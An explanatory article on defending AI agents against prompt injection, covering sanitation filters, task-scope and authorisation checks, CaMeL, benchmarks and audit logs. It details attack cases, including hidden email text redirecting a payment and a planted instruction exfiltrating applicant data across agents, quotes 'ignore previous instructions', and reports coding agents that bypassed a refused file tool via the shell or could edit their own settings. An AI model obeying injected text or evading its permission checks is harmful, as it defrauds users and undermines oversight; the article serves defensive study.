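# Guardrail agents against prompt injection: input sanitation, scope and authorisation checks, and audit logs for forensics

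## Prompt injection, guardrail agents and three reasons to refuse

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or operator. It became a practical security problem once companies connected language models to email, files and payment systems, because a misled model could then send money as well as write false text. One defence is a guardrail agent, a separate program or second language model that inspects what an AI agent reads and what it tries to do. It can refuse for three reasons: the incoming text contains something it should not, the action is unrelated to the task, or the person behind the request lacks the authority for it. If the guardrail agent also records each refusal and the reason for it, investigators can later reconstruct the attack.

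### How text in an email can steer an agent

An agent is a language model that can act through tools such as email, files, a shell (the computer's command line) or payments. The operator, usually a company, writes standing instructions, and the user adds a request. The model replies either with text for the user or with a tool call, which is a structured request to run one tool with given arguments. Ordinary software around the model runs the tool and returns the result. The model reads the result and keeps making calls until it returns a final answer. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this loop as its basic picture of an agent. Many agents find and call their tools through a common interface, the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

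Everything the model reads in this loop forms its context. *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (Bousetouane, 2026) lists system instructions, tool definitions, retrieved documents, memory, earlier turns and tool outputs as parts of that context. It holds both trusted and untrusted text, and the model processes both through the same mechanism. Developers can label an email as data, but the label is only more text in the context. If the email contains a sentence that reads like an order, the model has to infer whose order it is from the sentence's position and from wording the attacker chose.

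Riley Goodside showed that one line of input could make a model prompted to translate text print a taunt instead. Willison (2022) then proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for*, in which the attacker plants text where the model will later retrieve it, without ever interacting with the model.

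An injection is direct if someone types it into the prompt and indirect if it is in content that the model reads. Indirect injection is harder for a checker to handle because the user is innocent and the request is genuine. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, add a closely related attack that contains false data instead of instructions, such as an attacker's value for a sensitive financial parameter.

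Willison compared prompt injection to SQL injection, an old attack in which a user types database commands into a form field. A good remedy for SQL injection is the parameterised query, which sends the command and the data separately. He hoped for something similar in language models, but in April 2023 he added a note that it looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on current architectures. That is a strong reason to put some of the defence outside the model.

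### Where the checker stands and what it can decide

*GuardAgent* (2024), by its own account the first study of guardrails for language-model agents, used one agent to check another. Terms have been used inconsistently since then. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari, 2026) distinguishes guardrails, which screen content, from gateways, which intercept traffic between an agent and its tools, and from access control, which decides whether a specific action may run. Access control often relies on a policy engine, ordinary software that applies written rules to each request without using a language model. Any of these can serve as a guardrail agent if it is separate from the model it checks and its refusals are binding. A system prompt instruction to ignore suspicious emails does not qualify. A Microsoft post on its Agent Control Specification describes such instructions as useful but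 not enforceable, because they are in the same stream as the attacker's text.

The checker can go in four places. Microsoft's Foundry platform supports all four, according to its documentation, though the two involving tools are still in preview.

| Position | What the checker inspects | What a refusal there can stop |
|---|---|---|
| User input | The request, before the model reads it | Direct injection |
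| Tool result | The email, web page or file that a tool returns | Indirect injection, before it enters the context |
| Proposed tool call | The tool's name and arguments, before the tool runs | A harmful action, whatever led the model to it |
| Final output | The answer, before the user sees it | Leaked data or a malicious link in the answer |

The Agent Control Specification makes finer divisions. Its eight interception points include the agent's startup and shutdown and the moments just before and after each model call.

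A checker can only assess actions that pass through it. Toyoda and colleagues list 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect, and a gateway in front of the tool servers covers few of them. If the agent starts a program that opens its own network connection, the gateway never receives the request. By their analysis, five of the 15 paths can be checked only from inside the operating system's kernel, though their test workload exercised only four paths.

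At each position the checker can allow the item, block it, clean it (remove the offending part and pass on the rest) or escalate it to a person, who approves or rejects it. Products differ in which verdicts they offer. Microsoft's specification has allow, warn, deny and escalate, with redaction as an extra effect, while Foundry's guardrails for agents can only annotate and block. In OpenAI's developer documentation, human review pauses the run until a person or a policy decides. If the checker crashes or returns an unusable answer, a system that fails closed blocks the item. This is the safer choice, but it means a broken checker also stops legitimate work.

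### Three questions

Input sanitation (most papers write "sanitization") checks incoming text and removes or rejects what should not reach the agent. Kim and colleagues divide the methods into fixed rules and patterns, small trained classifiers, and prompted language models. A checker can also judge the source instead of the content, for example by admitting only web addresses on an approved list. Sanitation doesn't require knowledge of the user's task, so it is easy to install anywhere, but this also means that the check often examines text in isolation, without information about which tool is about to run. It can never be complete, because the same sentence may be a legitimate notice in one email and a fraud in another.

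*Does this action belong to the task?* Task scope is what the agent's job and the user's present request require. The checker can test whether an action is in scope by comparing the proposed tool call with the request, without recognising the injection. In *AgentDojo*, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried a simple version in which the model picks the tools it will need before it reads any outside data. For a request to summarise emails, it picks only the reading tool. In 17% of their test cases, however, the tools required for the user's task were also enough to carry out the attack. Ma and colleagues accordingly distinguish an attacker's aim of making the agent call a tool the user never asked for from that of making it call the right tool with the attacker's arguments. To catch a swapped argument, the checker needs information about where the argument came from or what it should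 be.

Authorisation scope is what the caller's role, grant or credential permits, regardless of the task. A policy engine can usually check whether a request is within this scope using a table of roles and limits.

Task scope and authorisation scope are easy to confuse, and much of the damage from prompt injection comes from actions that are authorised but outside the task. A clerk's login may permit hundreds of kinds of action when the clerk wants only one email summarised. The agent works with the clerk's credentials, so if instructions in an email lead it to attempt a payment, an authorisation check will allow it. Microsoft gives the example of a token for the chat service Slack, which is harmless for posting a meeting summary but dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document. According to Microsoft, traditional access control can check whether the credential may call the resource,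 but not whether the call is still safe given everything the agent has accessed. A request can also be within the task but unauthorised, as when a clerk honestly asks for a payment above their own limit.

### An invented example: the invoice assistant

In this invented example, a firm runs an assistant that reads supplier emails and pays invoices. The assistant acts for an accounts clerk, whose grant covers payments of up to €5,000 to any account. An attacker takes over the mailbox of a supplier, Northfield Paper, and sends the firm an email containing an instruction to pay a new account ending in 7731. Small changes to the clerk's request and the email determine which check catches the instruction.

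Suppose the clerk writes "Pay today's invoice from Northfield Paper". The email contains an ordinary invoice for €1,840 with the supplier's real account and, below it, a line in white text on a white background telling the assistant to use account 7731 instead. If the model obeys, the resulting tool call passes the scope check because the clerk asked for a payment to Northfield and named no account, and €1,840 is within the grant. Only sanitation can detect the attack, because it inspects the tool result, which contains invisible text addressed to a machine. It removes that line, and the assistant pays the account on the visible invoice.

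Now suppose the clerk had asked only for a summary of the day's supplier emails, and the attacker had written the order in visible text, as a polite note saying that Northfield has changed banks and that the outstanding €1,840 should go to account 7731. Real suppliers send notes like that, so sanitation lets it pass. The model treats the note as an instruction and proposes a payment. The clerk's grant would cover the payment, but the scope check compares the proposed call with the request and blocks it, because a summary doesn't require a payment.

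In the next case, only the authorisation check helps. The clerk again asks for the Northfield invoice to be paid, the note about the new bank is again visible, and the sum is €18,400. Input sanitation doesn't catch the note because it reads as normal business, and the scope check passes because the payment is the task. But the sum is above €5,000, so the checker escalates to the finance manager, who telephones Northfield and learns that nobody there has changed banks.

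The log then holds three short entries:

| Time | Position | Item checked | Verdict | Reason code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14 | Tool result | Email from Northfield Paper | Clean | Failed sanitation |
| 10:02 | Proposed tool call | Pay €1,840 to account 7731 | Block | Out of task scope |
| 11:40 | Proposed tool call | Pay €18,400 to account 7731 | Escalate | Invalid authorisation |

The reason code records the ground for the refusal. An audit log is an append-only record of such decisions and of the agent's actions, kept for later investigation (a log fit for that purpose has many more than five columns). Even here, an investigator can learn different things from each code. "Failed sanitation" means the problem was found in the email, and the model never read the order. "Out of task scope" is more worrying, because the model had already proposed a payment nobody asked for. "Invalid authorisation"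 shows very little on its own, because an honest invoice for €18,400 would have produced the same entry.

Another variant of the attack gives the guardrail agent none of the three reasons to refuse. The clerk asks for the invoice to be paid, the note is in plain sight, and the sum is €1,840. The text looks ordinary, the payment is part of the task, and the clerk is authorised to make it, so the money goes to the thief. Limiting the authorisation to accounts already in the supplier register would stop this, but every genuine change of bank would then have to wait for a person.

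### How trials are scored

Researchers test such defences by running an agent through many tasks with attacks planted in the data. The common test bed is AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. Li, Wen and colleagues still call it the most prevalent benchmark in *AgentDyn* (2026). AgentDojo simulates four settings: an office workspace, Slack, travel booking and banking. The first version has 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. It pairs every task with every goal in the same setting, which gives 629 attack cases. By 2026 there were more than 900 pairings, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). In one banking task, similar to the invoice example, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. One attacker goal in that setting is to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account.

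After each run, fixed code inspects the simulated mailbox or bank account to see what happened. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided a language model as judge because a successful injection might hijack the judge too. They report three figures:

- The attack success rate is the share of attack cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.
- Benign utility, which other papers call clean utility, is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack.
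- Utility under attack is the share of attack cases in which the agent completes the user's task correctly and without harmful side effects.

A checker that blocks everything has an attack success rate of zero, so the success rate means little without the utility figures. It leaves out false refusals, where the checker blocks a legitimate input or action. None of AgentDojo's three measures counts these separately, so readers have to infer them from the fall in benign utility once the checker is on. This gives only a rough estimate, because a defence can also change how well the model works. Several of the defences that Debenedetti and colleagues tried raised benign utility, though their injection detector lowered it a good deal through too many false alarms. WASP, a benchmark for web agents, in its original form records only whether the attack succeeds, as *Heads of Security* (2026) points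 out.

A low attack success rate may also have nothing to do with the defence. Ma and colleagues ran AgentDojo's standard hand-written attack on Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, and it succeeded in 0.3% of cases. Adding DRIFT, a defence that holds the agent to a plan drawn from the user's request, left the rate at 0.3% and reduced the share of tasks completed from 70.2% to 45.6%. Without the undefended run, DRIFT would appear highly effective on that model.

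An injection's success rate depends on the attack as much as on the model. An adaptive attack is designed or tuned against the defence being tested. Ma and colleagues built theirs by having a language model rewrite the injection over six rounds, using only how often each version worked as feedback. Against PIGuard, a classifier trained to spot injections, the standard attack never succeeded on GPT-4o-mini, while the rewritten one succeeded in 28.0% of cases. The attacker had no access to the model's internals and did not know which defence was running, so this is a fairly ordinary threat. A success rate measured only with fixed injections is best read as the least an attacker can achieve.

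An attack's success also depends on how much the user's request leaves open. Ma and colleagues sorted tasks by whether the request specifies everything, names the action but leaves details such as the payee to a file, or leaves the action itself to outside text ("do everything on my to-do list"). On an undefended GPT-4o-mini, the standard attack succeeded in 87.5% of cases when the action was open, against 63.9% and 43.3% in the other two groups. The average success rate therefore depends on the mix of tasks, and a company whose staff tend to give open-ended requests should expect more attacks to succeed than the average suggests.

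AgentDojo probably makes task-scope checks, in particular, look more effective than they are. Li and colleagues found that only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something, so a defence that fixes the plan at the start is rarely penalised for it. AgentDojo also contains few harmless instructions, such as "please log in first", that a crude filter would delete along with the attacks. All 60 tasks in their own benchmark, AgentDyn, require replanning and include such instructions. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) also criticises four of the five benchmarks it compares for pass-or-fail scoring, which loses information. In one AgentDojo case, the attacker wants the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email out the user's personal details. GPT-4o often did one of the two, but the score for that case was 0%.

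Figures from different papers are not always comparable, even when they all use AgentDojo. *StepGuard* (2026) runs its check before the tool call, whereas a sanitiser works on the tool result. *Heads of Security* dropped two workspace tasks for one model and five for another because those tasks could exceed the context limit.

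## What arguments and proofs say about the three checks

Some conclusions about guardrail agents follow from arithmetic or from how databases, access controls and language models work. These conclusions depend less than benchmark scores do on the attacks, tasks and models tested.

### Why SQL injection has a cure

Suppose a web page lets staff look up invoices by supplier, and a carelessly written program pastes whatever they type into a database command. A search for Northfield runs `SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE supplier = 'Northfield'`. If someone types `x' OR '1'='1` instead, the first quotation mark they typed ends the supplier name early, and the rest becomes part of the command. The condition is now true of every row, so the database returns every invoice.

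A parameterised query prevents this by sending the command first, with a placeholder for the visitor's text: `SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE supplier = ?`. The database parses the command before it fills in the text, which it then treats only as a name to look up. It searches for a supplier called `x' OR '1'='1`, finds none and returns nothing. The program doesn't have to recognise the attack, because no wording can change the structure of a command that has already been parsed.

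A language model has no equivalent of that first stage. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, explains that a model handles all text as tokens (words or fragments of words) and only predicts the next one. Natural language has no grammar that would let a parser tell commands from data. Training a model to prefer the operator's instructions only makes it less likely to obey an order in an email. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements by Zverev and colleagues in which neither prompting nor extra training reliably separated commands from data.

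David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection as fully as SQL injection. That judgement is about current models and doesn't prove that nobody could build one with a separate channel for data. Even such a model would solve only part of the problem. A parameterised query guarantees that the database treats "7731" as an account number, but it doesn't guarantee that the account belongs to Northfield Paper.

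Narisetty and colleagues, whose firm builds security tools based on rules enforced outside the model, point out that programmers cured SQL injection by changing the structure, not by getting better at spotting malicious queries. Programmers dealt with buffer overflows and malicious scripts in web pages the same way. This is discouraging for input sanitation, which mostly consists of spotting malicious text. An attacker can phrase the same order in endless ways, so David C warns against filters that look for known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions".

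### Anderson's three requirements

If nobody can enforce the separation inside the model, something outside it has to limit what the agent can do. A standard test for such mechanisms dates from 1972, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that compares every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program with a list of what its user may do. It has to meet three requirements:

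- The system must always invoke it.
- It must be tamper-proof.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson applied the requirements to the Honeywell 635 computer and its GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read or write files, the program called the operating system, most of which ran with that check switched off, so the check was not always invoked. The operating system itself did not qualify as the monitor either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify and several teams had already broken into it.

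A guardrail made of a language model can meet the first requirement if ordinary software sends every action through it. It has more trouble with the second, because it reads text that an attacker may have influenced, and that text can change its verdict without any change to its code. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined the model-based permission monitors in two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI. Both monitors received the text of the action they were judging. Codex CLI's monitor also received tool output and the agent's own justification, and the program kept the monitor's verdict in a file that the agent could write to. The study found a weakness in the design but did not demonstrate a working attack, since it did not try to craft text that would win approval for a harmful action.

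A language model cannot meet the third requirement, because nobody can inspect one and show that it will judge every possible input correctly. Testing cannot show this either. Anderson remarked that when a team of hired attackers fails to break in, the only safe conclusion is that the system's security is unknown. For the same reason, a low attack success rate in the experiments on guardrail models does not prove that a guardrail is secure.

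A policy engine does better. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes one called ARM and claims it has all three properties. ARM runs as a separate process, so the agent can't change ARM's rules, and it applies four layers of fixed checks, any of which can block a call. The claim that every call passes through ARM assumes the customer installs it so that the agent has no other route to its tools.

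That assumption often fails. Li and colleagues gave Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, a task that involved writing a file outside its permitted folder. The agent wrote the file through the shell in all five runs, in four of them after its file tool had refused. All three coding agents they tested could also edit their own settings files in their most permissive mode. Li and colleagues did not check whether the changes took effect, but a policy engine that keeps its rules in a file the agent can edit is hardly tamper-proof.

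Verification can show that a policy engine applies its rules as written, but not that the rules match what the firm intended. *Tether* (2026) presents a policy engine for command-line agents, built in Lean 4, a programming language in which people can write proofs that a computer checks. *Tether* also notes that earlier monitors assume each action is a structured call with a known meaning and an explicit target, while the meaning and target of a shell command may be unclear. If a language model writes the rules, as in some recent designs, some of the doubt about models applies to the rules too.

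| Requirement | Guardrail made of a language model | Policy engine |
|---|---|---|
| Always invoked | Depends on the installation | Depends on the installation, and often fails through a shell or a second tool |
| Tamper-proof | Fails in effect, because text from the attacker can change its verdict | Met if the agent can't write to its code, rules or stored verdicts |
| Small enough to verify | Fails | Can be met for the engine, but the rules still need human judgement |

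### Why a valid credential is not enough

A policy engine that meets all three requirements can still approve a theft. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a story, which he called nearly true, about Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers used a compiler (a program that translates code) stored in a system folder. The compiler had permission to write in that folder because it kept usage statistics there. It also let each customer name a file for debugging output. One customer gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same folder. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

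The compiler held authority from both the company and the customer, and had no way to specify to the operating system which one it was using. It used the company's authority to carry out the customer's request, even though no check malfunctioned.

The invoice assistant is in the same position when it uses the clerk's authority to pay account 7731 because of an instruction in an email. The only fact that would justify a refusal is that the clerk asked for just a summary, and the credential does not record this.

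Task scope can't replace authorisation either. If a dishonest clerk asks the agent to pay €18,400 into their own account, the payment is within the task's scope, and only a limit that doesn't depend on the request can stop it.

Hardy's remedy was a capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name. A customer with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it, so the compiler could no longer use the company's authority on that file by mistake.

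This works because an ordinary program can keep two tokens apart. A language model can't reliably keep track of whose wishes it is carrying out, which is why David C calls it an "inherently confusable deputy". He recommends reducing a model's privileges to those of whichever party's text it is processing, a rule that comes from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Narisetty and colleagues trace the same idea to Biba's 1977 integrity model, in which a program that has read untrustworthy data loses the right to authorise important actions.

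Under this rule, once the assistant has read Northfield's email, it can do only what Northfield may do in the firm's systems, which is presumably nothing. The rule stops the theft, but it also stops the assistant from paying a genuine invoice that arrives by email unless a person or a separate program takes over.

### CaMeL, a design with a guarantee

CaMeL (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tries to keep more of the agent's usefulness. It builds on Willison's 2023 idea of splitting the work between two models. The privileged model sees the user's request and can plan tool calls, but never reads untrusted content. The quarantined model reads the untrusted content but has no tools. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains that his version had a gap. If the quarantined model was extracting a recipient's address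 from a document, an attacker could trick it into returning a different one.

In CaMeL, the privileged model turns the request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. For "Pay today's invoice from Northfield Paper" the program might look like this (an invented example):

```
email   = get_email(sender="Northfield Paper", date="today")
account = quarantined_model("Find the account number", email)
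amount  = quarantined_model("Find the amount due", email)
pay(account, amount)
```

A custom interpreter then runs the program and attaches tags, also called capabilities in CaMeL, to every value. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the tags record where the value came from and who may read it. A value derived from another inherits its tags. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks the arguments and their tags and allows or denies the call. For example, the firm could require that an account number taken from an email match the supplier register, and have the clerk approve any exception.

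*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the two parts of the guarantee. The first is control-flow integrity, which means that the agent makes only tool calls that lie on some path through a plan fixed by the user's instruction and other trusted information. The second is that the interpreter enforces the chosen policy on every tool call.

In CaMeL, the privileged model writes a plan using only the user's request and the trusted descriptions of the tools, and the interpreter then runs that plan on whatever the tools return. Because the returned data is not an input to the planning, an attacker who controls all of it can affect which existing branch the plan takes and what values it handles, but can't add a step. If the clerk asks for a summary of the day's emails and the plan contains no payment, no email can cause one, however often the attacker tries.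 CaMeL therefore provides a task-scope check against added steps that doesn't depend on recognising an attack.

When the clerk does ask for a payment, the first part protects much less. The hidden line in Northfield's email can still make the quarantined model return account 7731, and the plan then pays that account. Only the second part can stop this, and only if somebody has written a suitable policy. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which models CaMeL mathematically, gives the example of an email tool. The tool's policy requires a trusted subject and body, so untrusted text provably can't affect them. This guarantee doesn't cover the recipient if the program took the address from an untrusted email.

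The guarantee also rests on several assumptions:

- The user's request is trustworthy. If a clerk pastes part of a malicious email into the request, the privileged model reads it as an instruction.
- The tags are correct from the start. Narisetty and colleagues found this under-specified in every system they surveyed.
- The interpreter works correctly, and the agent has no way to act except through it.
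- A single agent does the work.

The last assumption matters because many firms now have one agent delegate to others. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL but without additional policies. They asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack, and planted an instruction in the applicant database. The first agent fetched the data and the second summarised it, both following their plans. The second then put the summary into a written request to the third. The third agent treated this request as coming from its user, obeyed the planted instruction and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

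They also show that this problem is general. Under a mild assumption about what instructions the agents can receive, any such hierarchy with more than one agent and a tool that returns untrusted data violates control-flow integrity as a whole, even if each agent satisfies it. They propose passing untrusted values between agents through a separate channel. On their own benchmark, the attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the separate channel, so attacks did exploit the flaw in those trials, but rarely.

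The guarantee doesn't cover some harms. CaMeL is explicitly not meant to prevent false text, so an email could still put a wrong account number into the clerk's summary, and the clerk might then pay it by hand. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the CaMeL paper also demonstrates two side channels, which leak information without sending it openly. In one, the attacker triggers an error, and the point at which the program stops reveals something about the private data.

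The main drawback is reduced flexibility. Before the email is read, the privileged model has to plan every step that might be needed, so it can't follow a request such as "do everything on my to-do list", where the list itself determines the actions. Kim and colleagues describe a general trade-off of this kind, in which an agent that can choose its steps as it goes is more useful but gives an attacker more ways to redirect it. Narisetty and colleagues consider the deepest open problem in this approach to be tasks in which untrusted text must determine an action. The usual solution is to ask the user for approval, but people who see many such requests tend to start approving them without reading them.

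Narisetty and colleagues quote a result in which CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, against 84% for an undefended agent, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) reports a delay of more than ten seconds when the quarantined model processes ten emails, though reusing old plans and replacing some model calls with simple parsers cut delay and token use by up to half in internal tests. Someone also has to write and maintain the policies. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he finds such policies hard to think through.

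### Two calculations about imperfect filters

A sanitation filter or guardrail model makes prompt injection less likely to succeed but doesn't guarantee that it will fail. Suppose an injection has a 0.1% chance of success per attempt. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is 1 − 0.999^*n*, which is about 9.5% for 100 attempts and 63% for 1,000. An attacker can easily send more emails, so a success rate that looks negligible per attempt may not be negligible over a year.

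Real attempts are not independent. Narisetty and colleagues quote success rates for adaptive attacks on an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, in coding tasks: 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred. Independent attempts at 4.7% each would have given about 38% after ten and more than 99% after a hundred. The formula overstates the risk here, probably because some targets resist every attempt while others fail quickly. It can also understate the risk when an attacker learns from each refusal. If a limit makes an action impossible, the chance of success is zero for any *n*.

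The second calculation concerns false alarms. Suppose a company's agents read 1,000,000 inputs, of which 100 contain injections, and the filter detects 95% of the injections and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless inputs.

| | Injections | Harmless inputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| Passed | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms, about 0.94%, are real. If a person spends two minutes on each alarm, checking them all takes about 336 hours. If the filter blocks automatically, it stops 9,999 legitimate items. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to roughly 0.01%.

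The same filter would look excellent in a test where half of the inputs are attacks, because about 99% of its alarms would be real. A product's accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how common attacks were in the test. Because attacks on this company are rare, an audit log entry with the reason code "failed sanitation" is, without other evidence, probably a false alarm.

### Is a filter that catches 95% worth having?

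Willison, in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, is deeply suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because in web application security 95% is "very much a failing grade". He says the same of 99%. A detection rate is measured on a fixed collection of attacks, but a real attacker keeps looking for one that gets through. Experiments with adaptive attacks support his view for many published filters.

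The reply is that a filter doesn't have to be the last line of defence. David C thinks the best anyone can hope for is to make attacks less likely or less harmful, and he recommends combining measures that make injection harder with limits enforced by ordinary software. Narisetty and colleagues criticise filters but accept them as one layer among several.

Suppose 100 fraudulent emails reach the invoice assistant, and it obeys every one that passes the filter. A policy engine caps each payment at €5,000. Without a filter, the firm can lose up to €500,000. If the filter catches 95 of the emails, the firm can lose at most €25,000. If the attackers reword their emails until half get through, the maximum loss rises to €250,000, which is still half of what it would be without a filter. Without the cap, a filter that catches 95 emails still lets five through, and any one of them could empty the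 account.

Willison's objection is therefore convincing against a filter that is the only protection for something valuable, but much weaker against one backed by a hard limit. He doesn't oppose hard limits, and quotes with approval the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, it should be impossible for that input to trigger a consequential action. A filter can also catch attacks that stay within the limits, such as the hidden line that redirected a €1,840 payment in the invoice example. But a firm with a good filter may feel safe enough to loosen the limits, and David C advises buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

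He adds that attackers usually have to refine an injection before it works, so their failed attempts can reveal them early. With the numbers above, 99% of filter alarms are false, so alarms alone would be a poor way to notice these attempts. David C suggests watching for failed tool calls instead, which are probably a better signal because a harmless email may easily trip a filter but will seldom lead an agent to attempt a payment it isn't allowed to make.

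## Experiments on input sanitation

The 95% detection rate in the calculation above was hypothetical. A real filter's detection rate varies with the attacks it faces. In *WebAgentGuard*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested Meta's Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier, on two collections of attacks on web agents. It caught 93% of the attacks in one and none in the other. Results also depend on what the filter inspects, from single characters to the meaning of a whole page, and on whether the attacker had a chance to adapt to the filter.

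### Removing instructions and redacting secrets

Papers use "sanitising" to mean both removing planted instructions from incoming text and redacting secrets, such as passwords and access keys, from outgoing text.

Redacting secrets is usually easier than detecting injected instructions, because a program can hold a list of the secrets, while nobody can list every sentence that might work as an instruction. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 20,000 attacks on nine defence configurations by an automated attacker that revised its attempts over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked. The only defence that leaked nothing, in 15,000 attacks, was a filter in ordinary code that checked each answer before the user saw it. With only their default safety settings, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4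 leaked all the embedded secrets within ten rounds, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so later.

That is a good result for redaction, but redaction would not have stopped the payment to account 7731, which loses the firm money without leaking a secret. A test can also confuse redacting secrets with detecting injections. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences and found that one injection detector flagged the secret an attacker was trying to steal as an attack and redacted it. They excluded these cases because the theft failed even though the detector had missed the instruction behind it.

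### Decoding and normalising

An attacker can disguise an instruction by writing it in Base64 (a code that turns any text into letters, digits and a few symbols), by swapping letters for look-alikes from other alphabets, or by inserting invisible characters. A language model can often read the result, but a rule that searches for certain words won't match it. A sanitiser can therefore start by decoding the text and converting it to a standard form.

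*A Multi-Agent LLM Defense Pipeline Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2025) includes disguised instructions in a test of two older models. Without a defence, a third of the disguised instructions worked. The paper's defence treats quoted text, program code and Base64 as untrusted, but the paper does not measure how much that step contributed.

Decoding the input probably does little to stop a capable attacker. The automated search by Nasr and colleagues tried Base64, misspellings, other languages and unusual formats. But the successful attacks on filters that they print are all in readable English and resemble routine office notices, so there would be nothing to decode.

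### Comparing text with known attacks

The simplest filter blocks text that matches a known attack pattern. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues ran 100 attacks without such a filter and 100 with one, and successful attacks fell from 30 to zero. But the filter's patterns came from the same collection of attacks, so this result was almost guaranteed. Kim and colleagues observe that such rules take a lot of human effort and don't generalise well.

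Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026), in *ChannelGuard*, a different team, compare meanings instead of exact words. Their gate splits a text into sentences and uses a small model to turn each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings. It does the same for 20 known attack phrases and then computes a risk score:

risk(text) = max cos(e(s), e(b))

Here *s* runs over the sentences of the text, *b* over the 20 phrases, and *e* is the embedding. The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Because the score is the maximum over all sentences, an attacker can't lower it by surrounding a malicious sentence with harmless ones. The gate blocks text scoring 0.60 or more, cuts text scoring between 0.42 and 0.60 to its first two sentences, and passes everything else unchanged.

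This gate was placed at six points in a system where one model plans, others do the work and another combines the answers. The gates cover the user's request, tool results, stored memory and the messages between models. An attack counted as successful if it made a harmless marker word appear in the final answer. Each figure below comes from 30 trials.

| Agent model | Direct injection, no gates | Direct injection, with gates | Reworded attack, no gates | Reworded attack, with gates |
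|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 80.0% | 3.3% | 63.3% | 60.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.7% | 10.0% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5, behind Azure's filter | 33.3% | 16.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

Almost all of the improvement on the two open models came from the gate on the user's request. Without that gate, the attack success rate rose back to 73.3% on Qwen and 76.7% on Llama, while removing any other single gate made no difference on either model. The headline result therefore concerns direct injection and has little bearing on an assistant that reads suppliers' emails.

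The gate on tool results blocked all 30 indirect injection attacks on each of five models, but even with no gates, only 2 of the 30 succeeded on Qwen and none on the other four models. On GPT-5, Azure's built-in filter stopped 54 of 90 tool and memory attacks by itself. Hossain, Nipu and colleagues call this protection "borrowed safety" because it may disappear when a company changes its model or cloud provider. Unlike most evaluators, they traced which layer stopped each attack.

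The 95% interval for the true success rate is about 0.1% to 17% with one success in 30 trials, and about 2% to 27% with three. The fall from around 80% is much too large to be due to chance, but the difference between Qwen and Llama may be due to chance. On GPT-5, the complete set of gates let through 16.7% of direct injections in the main comparison and 6.7% in the gate-removal test, which gives an idea of how noisy these rates are.

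The reworded attacks came from an attacker who knew the 20 phrases and avoided them while keeping the meaning. Embeddings are supposed to capture meaning, so it's a little surprising that this worked so well. Lengthening the list didn't help, since the success rate of direct injection on GPT-5 was 6.7% with 5 phrases, 10.0% with 20 and 16.7% with 50, and it stayed roughly flat on the open models. A much stricter threshold of 0.15 blocked every direct injection, but would presumably block a lot of ordinary text too.

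At the normal threshold, the false refusal rate was zero on the open models and 3.3% on GPT-5. Accuracy on 30 maths problems didn't change. The harmless inputs were general-knowledge questions, which are easier to tell from an attack than a supplier's email that asks the reader to do something.

### Checks of format and length

A sanitiser can also restrict the form of the input without judging its content. Kim and colleagues describe guardrails that convert text into a structured format with typed fields. If the invoice assistant accepts only digits in the account field, nobody can put instructions there. But, like a parameterised query, this restriction can't ensure that the account is the right one.

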